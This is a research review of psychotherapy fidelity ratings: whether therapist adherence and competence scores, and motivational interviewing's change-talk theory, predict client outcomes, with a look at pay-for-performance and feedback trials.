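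An earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers found the opposite tendency, with a similar focus marginally related to improvement in a treatment that put more emphasis on behaviour. The 1996 study also measured only one kind of statement rather than adherence to the treatment as a whole. A later account from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes the 1996 finding as one about "strict therapist adherence", a broader claim than the coders' counts support.

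### Training therapists to follow a manual

In a study at Vanderbilt, sixteen therapists spent a year learning to follow a manual for time-limited dynamic psychotherapy, a brief psychodynamic treatment. Henry, Strupp and colleagues (1993), in *Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy*, found that the training changed their technique as intended. The therapists explored the therapeutic relationship more, encouraged clients to express feelings in the session, and asked more open questions. But, unexpectedly, they also treated their clients worse in some ways.

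In a companion paper, Henry, Schacht and colleagues (1993) describe an increase in negative exchanges between therapist and client. Therapists who reported being hostile and controlling towards themselves followed the techniques most closely. Earlier research had linked that trait to harmful behaviour in sessions. So a therapist with a high adherence score can be conscientious but also rather hard on people. The effects also differed between trainers, and every therapist took the training, so there was no untrained group to show what would have changed anyway.

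*The Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy* (Bein, Anderson and colleagues, 2000) compared the outcomes of patients whom the same therapists treated before and after the training. Each therapist treated two patients in his or her usual way, then two more with the new method. The study found no improvement in outcomes at the end of treatment, though a measure of interpersonal dependency a year later was consistent with some benefit. The Vanderbilt study is therefore evidence that therapists can gain technique while losing warmth and tact, but not that their clients did worse as a result.

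The problem may be temporary. Stiles and colleagues suggest that therapists following an unfamiliar protocol may attend less to the client until they have mastered it. They also point out that manuals don't call for rigid delivery. Beck's manual for depression advises therapists to adapt their approach to the patient and to expect some trial and error. A therapist who holds back a technique at the right moment may be following the manual well but still lose points on a scale that counts techniques.

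### Is a moderate amount best?

Adherence might help up to a point and then do harm. Suppose that adherence scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 go with improvements of 2, 8, 10, 8 and 2 points. Adherence matters a great deal here, but the correlation is exactly zero, because the rise and the fall cancel. To look for such a curve, researchers add a squared term:

improvement = a + b × adherence + c × adherence²

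If c is negative, the curve bends downwards and peaks where adherence equals −b ÷ 2c.

Barber, Gallop and colleagues (2006), in *The Role of Therapist Adherence, Therapist Competence, and Alliance in Predicting Outcome*, found signs of a curved link between adherence and outcome in individual drug counselling for cocaine users. The link also depended on the alliance. This fits the sessions in the study of depression, where similar techniques went well in a good relationship and badly in a strained one. But curves and interactions are much harder to estimate than straight lines, so a single result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

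Even a reliable curve would not mean that a moderate amount is right for each client. The three clients who need 2, 5 and 8 doses show why. If therapists choose doses without regard to need, clients who get 2 doses improve by 6 points on average (the mean of 12, 6 and 0), those who get 5 improve by 8, and those who get 8 improve by 6. Moderate doses look best, yet 5 is the right dose for only one client in three. Clients would improve by an average of 8 points if every therapist aimed for the middle, compared with 12 if each client got the dose they needed.

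Studies of tailored therapy test this more directly. Kramer and Stiles describe a comparison by Grawe, Caspar and Ambühl in which some therapists planned treatment around an individual analysis of each client's motives. Their clients did better on some outcomes than clients in therapies without the analysis, and their clients' initial characteristics were less predictive of their outcomes. This is what we would expect if the responsiveness argument is right, because a therapist who adapts well to a difficulty stops it from determining the result.

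Lambert's research used feedback instead of individual planning. Therapists received a warning when a client's symptom reports suggested that the client would deteriorate, but they still chose which techniques to use. According to Kramer and Stiles, the warnings reduced the deterioration rate by 20%.

### Do competence ratings escape the problem?

Competence ratings should be less affected by this problem, because raters are meant to credit the right technique at the right time. If a scale measured fit perfectly, a higher score would always be better. In the example above, the therapist who matched doses would score highest, ahead of the one who gave everybody 5. The argument is therefore much stronger against counts of techniques than against judgments of skill.

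It also predicts that competence is more closely related to outcome than adherence is. The pooled results are mixed. The ordinary analyses of adults fit the prediction, but those grouped by therapist don't, and in young people adherence is more closely related to outcome.

In practice, competence scales only partly measure how well a therapist's choices fit the client. On the CTRS, a therapist who doesn't try to include homework scores 0 on that item, even if the client arrived in no state to take any on. Raters can reward a good decision to leave homework out under other items, but the total still favours therapists who do a bit of everything.

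Kramer and Stiles observe that ratings of fit also give therapists no concrete guidance on what to do with the next client, because a high score for competence or alliance doesn't specify what the therapist did. Researchers who try to measure responsiveness itself have the same difficulty. Esposito, Cuomo and colleagues, in *The assessment of therapist responsiveness in psychotherapy research*, found that responsiveness still lacks a clear definition and is hard to tell apart from attunement, flexibility and empathy.

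Elkin and others (2014) tried both approaches. Observers rated specific behaviours in five-minute segments, such as making eye contact or responding to feelings, and also gave each whole session overall ratings. Kramer and Stiles report that the overall ratings predicted how clients rated the relationship early in therapy and whether they dropped out. The only set of specific behaviours that predicted dropout was a negative one, made up of lecturing, criticising and disrupting the flow of the session. The best amount of these for any client is presumably zero, so a simple count works. For the same reason, the part of an adherence scale that lists things to avoid may be more trustworthy than the part that lists things to do.

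### What can a rater tell from one session?

A rater can hear some mismatches between what the client needed and what the therapist did. For example, the woman who had seen her husband with someone else kept returning to the same subject. Stiles and colleagues quote a clinical rule of thumb that if clients keep saying the same thing after a reflection, the therapist hasn't understood it.

How a client responds just after an intervention is also informative. In a study by McCullough and others that Stiles and colleagues cite, the overall frequency of several interventions did not predict outcome. But clients did better when they showed feeling after interpretations, and worse when they responded defensively to interventions of any kind. This pattern might partly reflect which clients were easier to treat, but a rater can see these responses from the recording alone.

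Other needs can't be heard in a session. A rater who hears a therapist use a technique 5 times can't tell whether the client needed it 2 times or 8, particularly if some of the work was done in earlier sessions. Clients' requests are an imperfect guide, since someone who asks for reassurance may need to manage without it. Stiles and colleagues retell a case in which a therapist sharply ordered an adolescent to take his dirty shoes off the couch. The remark apparently ended a long stalemate, because the boy's father had never set him any limits. A rater who didn't know about the father would probably have marked the therapist down for rudeness.

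Raters could do better if they knew more about the client. In a study of three cases of brief therapy by Silberschatz, Fretter and Curtis, judges rated how well each interpretation suited a written account of the client's problems and goals. Kramer and Stiles report that in all three cases clients worked more productively when the interpretations were more suitable, while the type of interpretation made no difference. However, the study covered only three cases, and productive work in a session is not a treatment outcome. The ratings also depend on who writes the account, because clinicians from different schools can describe the same client's needs differently.

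## Does motivational interviewing work the way its ratings assume?

Motivational interviewing probably works only partly in the way its ratings assume. Raters give counsellors credit for getting clients to argue for change, and counsellors with better technique hear slightly more arguments for change relative to arguments against it. But the number of arguments for change doesn't predict whether clients go on to change. Arguments against change predict worse results, though perhaps only because the clients who make them were already unlikely to change.

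Most studies of fidelity ratings compare a rating with an outcome and measure nothing in between. Researchers who study motivational interviewing (MI) have also coded what clients say during the session, so they can check separately whether good technique changes what clients say and whether those statements predict later behaviour.

### The theory behind the ratings

Miller and Rose set out the theory in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009). Skilled counselling draws out change talk, the client's own arguments for changing, and reduces sustain talk, the client's arguments for staying the same. This shift then leads clients to change their behaviour. Researchers call this the technical hypothesis. It draws on the idea that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing themselves, so a smoker who spends half an hour explaining why she wants to stop may persuade herself.

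Both kinds of talk count only if they concern the behaviour the counselling is meant to change. Under the coding rules in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), a smoker's reluctance to move to a new flat is neutral unless it bears directly on her smoking.

Two of the MITI's four overall ratings, cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk, are based on this theory. According to the scoring table in *MIThinker* (2026), a counsellor gets a 5 for cultivating change talk by working hard throughout to deepen or strengthen the client's case for change. That effort helps clients only if it affects what they say and this in turn affects their behaviour.

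Miller and Rose also proposed a relational hypothesis, in which clients change because the counsellor is empathic, accepting and respectful of their autonomy. If these qualities produce most of the benefit, change talk may be a by-product. Clients who feel understood may speak more freely about wanting to change, but they might do just as well if the counsellor didn't steer the conversation.

### Coding a conversation in sequence

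To test the technical hypothesis, coders divide a session into utterances and label each one. They label the counsellor's behaviour as MI-consistent (such as open questions, reflections and affirmations), MI-inconsistent (such as confrontations, warnings and unsolicited advice) or neither, and the client's statements as change talk, sustain talk or neutral.

Suppose a counsellor asks a woman what bothers her about smoking. She says, "I can't get up the stairs without stopping, and my daughter's started pretending to smoke a pencil." The counsellor says, "You don't want her growing up thinking it's normal." She replies, "I'd hate that. But it's the only ten minutes I get to myself." The counsellor says, "You'd miss that time," and she says, "I'd go mad without it." The counsellor then tells her to try patches, and she answers, "They don't work on me."

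A coder would record three MI-consistent behaviours (a question and two reflections) and one MI-inconsistent behaviour (the advice). The client made three statements of change talk (about the stairs, her daughter and how she'd hate her to think smoking was normal) and three of sustain talk. Many studies use only totals like these, which don't show that the reflection about her daughter drew out change talk while the one about her ten minutes drew out sustain talk.

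Sequential coding keeps track of the order in which things are said. Researchers count how often each kind of client statement comes straight after each kind of counsellor behaviour, then compare each count with the number expected by chance. Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, used this method on 35 sessions of substance use treatment.

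*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* gives the probabilities for 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When therapists asked about not taking medication, the next statement was sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. When they asked about both sides, the figures were 19% and 36%. The odds ratio compares the odds of change talk after the two kinds of question:

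odds ratio = (0.36 ÷ 0.64) ÷ (0.08 ÷ 0.92) ≈ 6.5

The patients largely talked about whatever the therapist had raised. Reflections had a similar effect, with change talk usually following reflections about taking medication and sustain talk following reflections about not taking it. But when therapists affirmed a strength or emphasised that the choice was the patient's, both of which MITI coders count, patients responded with a neutral statement nine times out of ten.

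The order of events doesn't prove that the counsellor influenced the client. A client already explaining why she wants to quit may continue regardless of what the counsellor says. It is also hard to answer a question about skipping tablets without mentioning a reason for skipping them.

### What two meta-analyses found

*The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 studies with 1,004 clients. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies with 3,025 clients, mostly people who drank or used drugs and had not sought treatment. The reviews share some studies, so their results are not independent. In the table, a positive correlation with outcome means that clients did better, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

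| Link | 2014 review | 2018 review |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent behaviour and change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent behaviour and sustain talk | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.40 |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and change talk | −0.17 | near 0 (n.s.) |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and sustain talk | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Share of behaviour that is MI-consistent and share of client talk that is change talk | not tested | 0.11 |
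| Change talk and outcome | 0.06 (n.s.) | near 0 (n.s.) |
| Sustain talk and outcome | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Balance of change and sustain talk, and outcome | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Counsellor's empathy and outcome | not tested | 0.04 (n.s.) |

Much of the 0.55 correlation between MI-consistent behaviour and change talk may come from differences in session length. Sessions in the 2018 review lasted from 15 minutes to two hours. Longer sessions contain more reflections and more change talk, even if neither affects the other.

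Session length could also help explain why good technique was correlated with more sustain talk, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Magill and colleagues accept that length may account for part of the correlation, but also argue that a good counsellor makes it safe for clients to explore both sides.

Two ways of dealing with the problem of length give much smaller correlations. In the 2014 review, the correlation between MI-consistent behaviour and change talk averaged 0.09 in studies that used sequential coding and 0.52 in studies that used session totals. In the 2018 review, the correlation between the share of MI-consistent behaviour and the share of change talk was 0.11. The two methods measure slightly different things, but both results suggest that technique has at most a small effect on the conversation.

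Two of the MITI's summary scores correlated even more weakly with the client's share of change talk. The correlation was only 0.05 for the percentage of reflections that were complex, and 0.03 and not significant for the ratio of reflections to questions. A counsellor moves from "fair" to "good" on the MITI if she goes from one reflection per question to two, but these studies give little reason to expect that her clients will talk differently.

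In both reviews, clients who voiced more sustain talk had worse outcomes, but change talk did not predict later behaviour. Pace and others found the same pattern in a separate meta-analysis of 19 studies. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* also reports it in a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, where better drinking outcomes depended on less sustain talk rather than more change talk.

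Romano and Peters were more favourable to the theory. They reviewed 37 studies in *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (2014) and concluded that clients' language in favour of change was consistently related to good outcomes. But they relied on reported results, which are prone to publication bias. For the 2018 meta-analysis, Magill and colleagues asked the original researchers for their data and obtained it for 34 of 36 samples, so their averages are less vulnerable to that bias.

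The relational hypothesis did no better, so for now the weak evidence for the technical hypothesis isn't evidence that empathy explains the outcomes instead. Neither empathy nor "MI Spirit", a rating of the counsellor's general manner, significantly predicted outcomes. But the test was weak because the counsellors were trained, closely monitored and mostly good at both, with average ratings of 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5. Magill and colleagues recommend testing the hypothesis in ordinary services, where counsellors differ more.

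### What a single correlation hides

If technique affects behaviour only by changing what clients say, and nothing else connects the two, we can estimate the correlation between technique and outcome by multiplying the correlations along the way. Using the shares of MI-consistent behaviour and change talk from the 2018 review, this gives

r = 0.11 × 0.16 ≈ 0.02

Even the upper ends of the two 95% intervals, 0.18 and 0.22, multiply to only 0.04. A study would need roughly 25,000 clients to have an 80% chance of detecting the central estimate. So it isn't surprising that Power and colleagues found no positive link between competence and outcome in substance use treatment.

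A correlation near zero could mean that counsellors had no influence on the conversation, or that they had a lot of influence but the conversation had no effect on behaviour. A service would need to respond differently in each case. Better training might help counsellors who can't draw out change talk. But if change talk doesn't affect drinking, the same training would produce more change talk without reducing drinking.

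*Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ* analysed 170 real veterinary consultations. Clients of trained vets with moderate MI skills voiced about 1.5 times as much change talk as clients of untrained vets with poor skills. However, the researchers found no association between skill and either sustain talk or the proportion of change talk, the two measures that predicted behaviour in the meta-analyses.

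Counsellors can also use the techniques without getting the intended response. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* describes earlier research at the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, where counsellors used MI techniques consistently but did not use them strategically enough to draw out the change talk needed. They might still have scored well on a count of techniques.

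Some of the link between ratings and change talk may also come from the client. A client who arrives with many reasons to quit, and talks about them, gives the counsellor more chances to encourage that talk.

Motivational interviewing still seems to work. An overview of four meta-analyses, cited by Magill and colleagues in 2014, found it better than no treatment and about as good as other established treatments. In 2018 they concluded that more must be happening in sessions than the theory specifies.

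### Balance and strength

Defenders of the theory can reply that counting change talk is the wrong test, because what matters is the balance between change talk and sustain talk:

balance = change talk ÷ (change talk + sustain talk)

In the 2018 review, the balance between change talk and sustain talk predicted outcomes (0.16), but sustain talk alone predicted them at least as well (0.19). A good reason to prefer the balance to a simple count is that talkative clients give more arguments on both sides.

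Two different conversations can also have the same balance. Suppose a client makes 20 statements of change talk and 10 of sustain talk, a balance of 67%. The counsellor could raise it to 80% either by drawing out another 20 statements of change talk or by halving the sustain talk. The evidence from separate counts favours halving the sustain talk.

Still, change talk might matter even though its own correlation with outcome is zero. Suppose that the counts of change talk and sustain talk correlate with each other at ρ, because some clients talk more than others. Among clients with the same amount of sustain talk, the standardised effect of change talk on outcome would then be

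β = 0.19 × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If ρ were 0.5 (an invented figure), β would be 0.13, so more change talk would go with better outcomes at a given level of sustain talk. But the two counts together would correlate with outcome at only 0.22, barely above the 0.19 for sustain talk alone. The defenders may be right that change talk contributes something, but it would add little to the prediction.

They also argue that the strength of a statement matters more than the number of statements. "I guess my drinking is creating problems for me" and "I hate what drinking has done to me!" each count once, although the second is much stronger. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* describes a system in which coders rate strength from −5 to +5. Amrhein and others, who developed the approach, found in 2003 that strong commitment late in a session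 predicted success a year after treatment for drug use.

The pooled 2014 figure for balance was only 0.12, and four of the six studies behind it used the average strength of clients' commitment, so strength doesn't clearly predict outcomes better than counts do. Few studies measure strength, and coders often disagree about it.

The strength of change talk may matter only in some circumstances. *Under what conditions?* (Gaume, Magill and colleagues, 2013) examined whether it explained drinking three months later in 174 sessions with young Swiss men who drank heavily, and whether this depended on the counsellor and client. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* cites research by Gaume and others as suggesting that change talk may work only with more experienced counsellors and clients with more severe alcohol problems. That is plausible, but researchers can usually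 find some subgroup in which a theory holds, so the result needs replication.

Some kinds of change talk may matter more than others. Magill, Bernstein and colleagues (2018), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, pooled 13 studies of addictive behaviour with 1,556 clients and separated seven kinds of statement, including reasons, desire, ability and commitment. The number of commitment statements did not predict outcomes, contrary to what we would expect from Amrhein's findings.

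The only kind of change talk linked to outcomes was a leftover category of vague or hypothetical statements, such as a client's claim that she could quit if she spent a month on a desert island. Clients who made more of these statements did slightly worse. The link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed any one of several studies, so it may be due to chance.

The direction of a client's talk over a session may be more informative than the total. Ali, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*, used language models to code 106 sessions and measured how change and sustain talk shifted during each one. The slope correlated at 0.28 with an outcome surveyed a week later. This is the most encouraging recent result for the theory, but its 95% interval, about 0.09 to 0.45, includes the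 0.16 found for balance. A week is also a short time to judge whether someone has changed a habit.

### Does client talk cause the change?

Sustain talk could predict bad outcomes without causing them. People who don't want to stop drinking say so, and then keep drinking. In the 2018 review, Magill and colleagues pooled raw correlations, without adjusting for how much clients drank before the session. Heavier drinkers may defend their drinking more and still be drinking more six months later, even if nothing said in the session affected their drinking.

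The timing of sustain talk gives some support to this explanation. Magill and colleagues cite a study by Rodriguez and others in which clients who later reported substance use had voiced more sustain talk early in the session, before the counsellor had much time to influence them. If early sustain talk mostly reveals what clients already intend, a counsellor may soften it without changing the outcome.

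Clients may also offer change talk because they think the counsellor wants to hear it. Miller and Rollnick, the founders of motivational interviewing, call this "dubious change talk" and advise counsellors to explore it further. A counsellor who presses for change talk to get a higher rating may therefore hear more of it from clients who have no more intention of changing than before. Clients have less reason to fake sustain talk, which may be why it is the better predictor.

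## Does raising therapists' ratings help their clients?

Trials so far have found little evidence that raising therapists' ratings helps their clients. Researchers have raised ratings by paying therapists for good scores and by giving them regular feedback, but the clients did not clearly improve more on the problem they sought treatment for. Most of the trials were too small to detect a modest benefit, so they are better evidence against a large benefit than a small one.

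These trials test cause and effect. The DFG, Germany's public research funder, notes in its description of one trial that correlations can't establish causation.

### Paying therapists for good ratings

*Using Pay for Performance to Improve Treatment Implementation for Adolescent Substance Use* (Garner, Godley and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest trial, which involved 29 community organisations in the United States, 105 therapists and about 950 young patients with complete data. All the organisations used the Adolescent Community Reinforcement Approach, a behavioural programme that tries to make other activities rewarding enough to replace drugs and alcohol.

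The researchers randomised whole organisations. If only some therapists in a team could earn bonuses, the others might have worked harder out of rivalry or less hard out of resentment. Both groups had the same training, which included a workshop of three and a half days, telephone coaching every two weeks and feedback on recorded sessions. Therapists in 14 of the organisations could also earn two bonuses:

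- $50 for each month in which a randomly chosen session showed competence. The therapist had to carry out at least one of the programme's procedures with every part of it rated 3 or more out of 5.
- $200 for each patient who received at least 10 of 12 listed procedures within 14 weeks, over no fewer than seven sessions.

Garner, Godley and colleagues (2010) estimated in their trial protocol, *The Reinforcing Therapist Performance (RTP) experiment*, that a full-time therapist would earn about $1,400 to $2,400 extra a year, or 4% to 7% of a typical salary. They acknowledged that evidence linking competence to outcomes was limited, but thought therapists would find competence a sensible thing to reward.

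| Result | With bonuses | Without bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists showing competence | 24.0% | 8.9% |
| Patients who received the full set of procedures | 17.3% | 2.5% |
| Patients in remission | 41.8% | 50.8% |

The differences in competence and delivery were statistically significant, but the difference in remission, reported in Medical Xpress' *Pay for performance may improve treatment implementation for adolescent substance use disorders* (2012), was not. The bonuses would seem to have done significant harm if every patient counted as an independent case, but patients in the same organisation tend to have similar results, so they aren't independent. If organisations account for 5% of the variation in remission, the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points worse with bonuses to about 2 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

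According to The Mental Elf, a blog that reviews mental health research, the researchers suggested that the bonuses had less room to help because patients in both groups did better than usual. This explanation is not very convincing, because about half the patients were still not in remission. Also, before the trial, about 46% of the same therapists' patients had been in recovery three months after starting treatment, a higher rate than in the bonus group.

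It is more likely that the bonuses changed treatment for too few patients. Even with the $200 on offer, five patients in six did not receive the full set of procedures. The researchers later reported that patients who did receive it had 1.91 times the odds of recovery. Starting from a recovery rate of 45%, that would mean about 61%, a gain of 16 points. The bonuses gave the full set to an extra 14.8% of patients, so the expected gain across the whole group is

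0.148 × 16 ≈ 2.4 percentage points

A trial with 29 organisations had almost no chance of detecting a gain this small. The real gain is probably even smaller, because adolescents have to attend at least seven sessions to count, and those who keep attending may already be doing well. Earlier research has the same weakness. *Adolescent community reinforcement approach in secure care for adolescents with substance use* cites a recovery rate of 55% for adolescents who received at least 12 of the programme's procedures and 35% for those who received fewer, but that research did not assign the number of procedures at random. The researchers found no significant link between therapists' competence and remission.

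The bonuses may also have changed what therapists recorded more than how they treated patients. A patient counted as having received the full set of procedures only if a rater could hear it on the recordings. Before the trial, therapists had recorded only 41% of their sessions, and by their own account 19.2% of patients had received the full set. During the trial, raters confirmed the full set for 2.5% of patients in the group without bonuses and 17.3% in the group with them. Therapists may have exaggerated before the trial, or they may have been delivering the full set all along but not recording it until bonuses depended on the recordings.

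The competence result has a similar problem. Raters scored a therapist's session for the month only if the therapist had submitted at least 80% of that month's recordings. If the researchers counted the other months as failures, as the protocol implies, part of the rise from 8.9% to 24.0% came from therapists submitting more recordings. Bias in the ratings is a less likely explanation, because a second rater who did not know which organisations offered bonuses agreed with the main rater 95% of the time.

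*Pay-for-performance as a cost-effective implementation strategy* (Garner, Lwin and colleagues, 2018), a later paper, reports a much better result for patients, but not from comparing abstinence in the two randomised groups. It reports that the bonuses increased days of abstinence per patient by 325%, for a 5% increase in costs. To get this figure, Garner and colleagues pooled the groups, estimated how much more abstinent patients were if they had received the full set of procedures, and credited the bonuses with that difference for each extra patient who received the full set. This is why the increase in abstinence exactly matches the 325% increase in the number of patients who received it. The calculation assumes that the procedures caused the difference in abstinence, which a randomised comparison should test.

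Payment schemes elsewhere in medicine have had similar results. *Pay-for-Performance Programs Do Not Improve Health Outcomes* (Boggs, 2017) describes a systematic review which found that such schemes may improve how care is delivered in some settings but do not consistently improve patients' health in any setting.

### Feedback on competence

The Mainz trial mentioned earlier tests more directly whether competence itself helps. It followed a pilot study of competence feedback with 19 trainees and 19 patients, reported in *Competence feedback improves CBT competence in trainee therapists* (Weck, Kaufmann and Höfling, 2017). The full trial, reported in *Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome* (Weck, Junga and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 67 trainees, who treated 114 patients with major depression, to receive feedback or not. Trainees in both groups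 offered each patient 20 sessions of CBT and had supervision after every fourth session.

Experienced therapists watched videos of the feedback group's sessions 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 and scored them on a 14-item German version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale. The trainees received reports, which Weck, Junga and colleagues describe in *Effects of Competence Feedback on Psychotherapy Trainees' Self-Perceived Competence, Professional Self-Confidence*. A tick marked each item with a score above 4, and an exclamation mark meant room for improvement. From the second report on, trainees also got a smiley for every point they had gained. The reports included concrete advice, such as cutting short a patient's complaints about her mother to leave time to discuss homework.

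The feedback raised competence scores by more than half a standard deviation, though the raters were not blind to it. Depression fell in both groups, with no evidence that it fell further in the feedback group. The alliance improved equally in both groups, whether patients or therapists rated it.

Higher competence predicted lower depression towards the end of treatment, but at the start, more severe depression predicted higher competence scores. Neither finding comes from comparing the randomised groups, so both have the same weakness as other correlations.

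How large a benefit should the researchers have expected? If the feedback raised competence by about 0.7 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of competence improves a patient's outcome by b standard deviations, then

gain = 0.7 × b

The feedback group had 63 patients and the other group had 51. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(1/63 + 1/51), or 0.19 standard deviations.

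| Benefit per SD of competence (b) | Expected gain for patients | Chance that a trial this size detects it | Patients needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.05 SD | 6% | 13,000 |
| 0.17 | 0.12 SD | 10% | 2,200 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 SD | 20% | 700 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 SD | 46% | 260 |

The average correlations between competence and outcome were 0.07 in the 2010 review and 0.17 in the 2022 review. Even on the generous assumption that competence caused the whole correlation, the trial had only about a one in ten chance of detecting the benefit. The real chance was probably somewhat higher, because patients reported their depression after every session and the researchers could use all those reports.

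If the two groups had the same average outcome at the end, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.37 to 0.37 standard deviations. So the trial is decent evidence that this kind of feedback doesn't improve outcomes by half a standard deviation, but it can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

It also doesn't show what would have happened if the trainees had been much less skilled. All of them had spent at least a year in CBT training, taken a 16-hour course on depression and received regular supervision. The feedback may have improved skills that were already good enough for most patients, so a service could not conclude that it could safely stop training its therapists.

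### Training in motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing researchers can also check whether training therapists changes what clients say. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* describes a trial that randomly assigned 140 clinicians to five kinds of training. Everyone received a textbook and seven demonstration videos. After four months, only one group's clients expressed significantly more change talk and less resistance than at the start. That group's clinicians had attended a workshop, received feedback on coded sessions and had telephone coaching on six sessions with clients.

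This suggests that intensive training can affect the conversation, and that a workshop alone probably isn't enough. But a significant change in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differed. More change talk is also a weak sign of benefit, because the amount of change talk doesn't predict whether clients change.

*Testing the incremental effectiveness of pay-for-performance to improve implementation* (Garner, Tueller and colleagues, 2024) summarises the most encouraging evidence, a trial in 39 HIV service organisations. Researchers randomly assigned clients who had problems with alcohol or drugs to usual care, either alone or with a single 15- to 30-minute session of motivational interviewing. They also randomly assigned the organisations to standard staff training, either alone or with monthly meetings that helped the team put the sessions into practice.

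In organisations with the extra meetings, staff delivered more sessions and scored higher for quality. The interviewing session significantly reduced clients' use of their main substance in those organisations, but not in the ones with standard training. This is what we would expect if better sessions help clients more. But again, a significant result in only one group doesn't by itself show that the effects differed between groups, and the meetings may have helped in other ways, such as by getting managers to give staff enough time.

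Garner and colleagues then tested paying staff in 26 HIV service organisations, all of which received the training and the monthly meetings. In half of them, staff also earned $10 for each interviewing session and another $10 if scoring software gave it at least 6 out of 12, a score at the 80th percentile in the previous trial. Later they could also earn $30 for attending consultation or planning meetings, so the trial did not test payment for quality alone.

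Staff who could earn bonuses delivered 115 sessions, compared with 36 in the other group. The estimated effect on quality was also large, but not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Garner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Kim and others that found incentives generally increase the quantity of work more than its quality. The bonuses had no significant effect on how many days clients used their main substance (p = 0.59), but clients' anxiety fell more in the bonus group (p = 0.04).

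The improvement in anxiety may have little to do with better sessions. The researchers averaged the change in clients' anxiety for each staff member and entered zero for staff who had seen no clients. Since the bonuses led to more than three times as many sessions, they could have improved this measure even if each session helped as much as before. The evidence is also sparse, because only 70 clients in the bonus group and 23 in the other completed the follow-up. The trial stopped early when the lead researcher changed jobs. The journal version, *Using incentivization as a strategy to improve implementation* (Garner, Tueller and colleagues, 2025), recommends that national training centres use the incentives. That is reasonable if the aim is to reach more clients, but the trial gives little support for paying for higher scores.

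### Showing therapists their clients' symptom scores

Therapists can also get feedback on how their clients are doing, rather than on how the session sounded. The warnings in Lambert's research were feedback of this kind, and they cut the deterioration rate by 20%. If that is a relative reduction, and about 5% of clients would otherwise get reliably worse, as in the study of English trainees, the warnings would prevent deterioration in about one client in 100.

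The effect is modest, but clients did benefit, whereas the trial of competence feedback did not find a benefit to clients. One plausible reason is that a warning alerts the therapist that the current approach is failing a particular client, and leaves the therapist to work out what to change. A competence report might recommend setting homework more carefully, even if homework isn't what this client needs.

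The comparison is only rough because the studies measured different outcomes. If the share of patients who got worse fell from 5% to 4%, the group's average depression score would barely change, and a trial with 114 patients could not detect the drop. Competence feedback might have kept a few patients from getting worse without anyone noticing. A fairer test would randomly assign therapists to receive competence reports, symptom warnings, both or neither, and measure the same outcomes for all their clients.

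Symptom scores could also become less trustworthy if therapists' pay depended on them. A therapist could encourage clients to report milder symptoms on the questionnaire, or avoid clients who seemed unlikely to recover. Therapists have much less reason to do either when the scores only guide treatment.

### Do therapists learn to satisfy raters?

There is little direct evidence that therapists deliberately game their ratings. The clearest sign of concern is the 80% rule in the trial of adolescent treatment, which Garner and colleagues introduced because therapists might otherwise upload only the sessions they expected to pass. The rule shows the researchers took that risk seriously, but not that any therapist did this.

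There is better evidence from general medicine that professionals respond to the exact terms of a payment. In a Harvard dissertation on a scheme that paid English general practices for the quality of their care, Richardson found distinct changes in behaviour around the thresholds at which payments started or stopped. Such changes need not be dishonest, because a doctor who gives extra attention to a patient just short of a target may help that patient, though someone further from the target may get less attention as a result.

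Therapists' ratings could rise without a matching benefit to clients because of gaming, honest practice or selection. In gaming, therapists behave differently when they are being rated, for example by asking for feedback only in recorded sessions. In honest practice, therapists work on whatever the scale rewards, and clients gain only if those things matter. In selection, therapists submit their better sessions, so ratings can rise without any change in the therapy.

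The Mainz trial looks most like honest practice. The trainees who received feedback raised their self-ratings on the 14 items the reports covered from an average of 3.45 to 3.91 out of 6, while the other trainees' self-ratings barely changed. But their general confidence as therapists did not grow significantly more than the other group's. Weck and colleagues conclude that specific training has specific effects. Selection can't explain the raters' higher scores, because they scored the same five sessions for each patient. Researchers could test whether the improvement went beyond the scale by rating the sessions again on skills the reports never mentioned.

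### Choosing which session to submit

Some certification schemes let candidates choose their own recordings, which could greatly raise their chance of passing. Suppose a trainee averages 33 on the CTS-R, where 36 is a pass, and their totals vary from session to session with a standard deviation of 5. A randomly chosen session would pass about 27% of the time. If the trainee recorded five sessions, could tell which was best and submitted that one, the chance of passing would be about 80%.

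Trainees may not be able to tell, however. At the start of the Mainz trial, the correlation between trainees' ratings of their own competence and the independent ratings was only 0.04. By the end it was 0.35. If a trainee's judgment of each recording correlates at ρ with the rater's, the expected score of the recording that seems best out of five is

33 + ρ × 1.16 × 5

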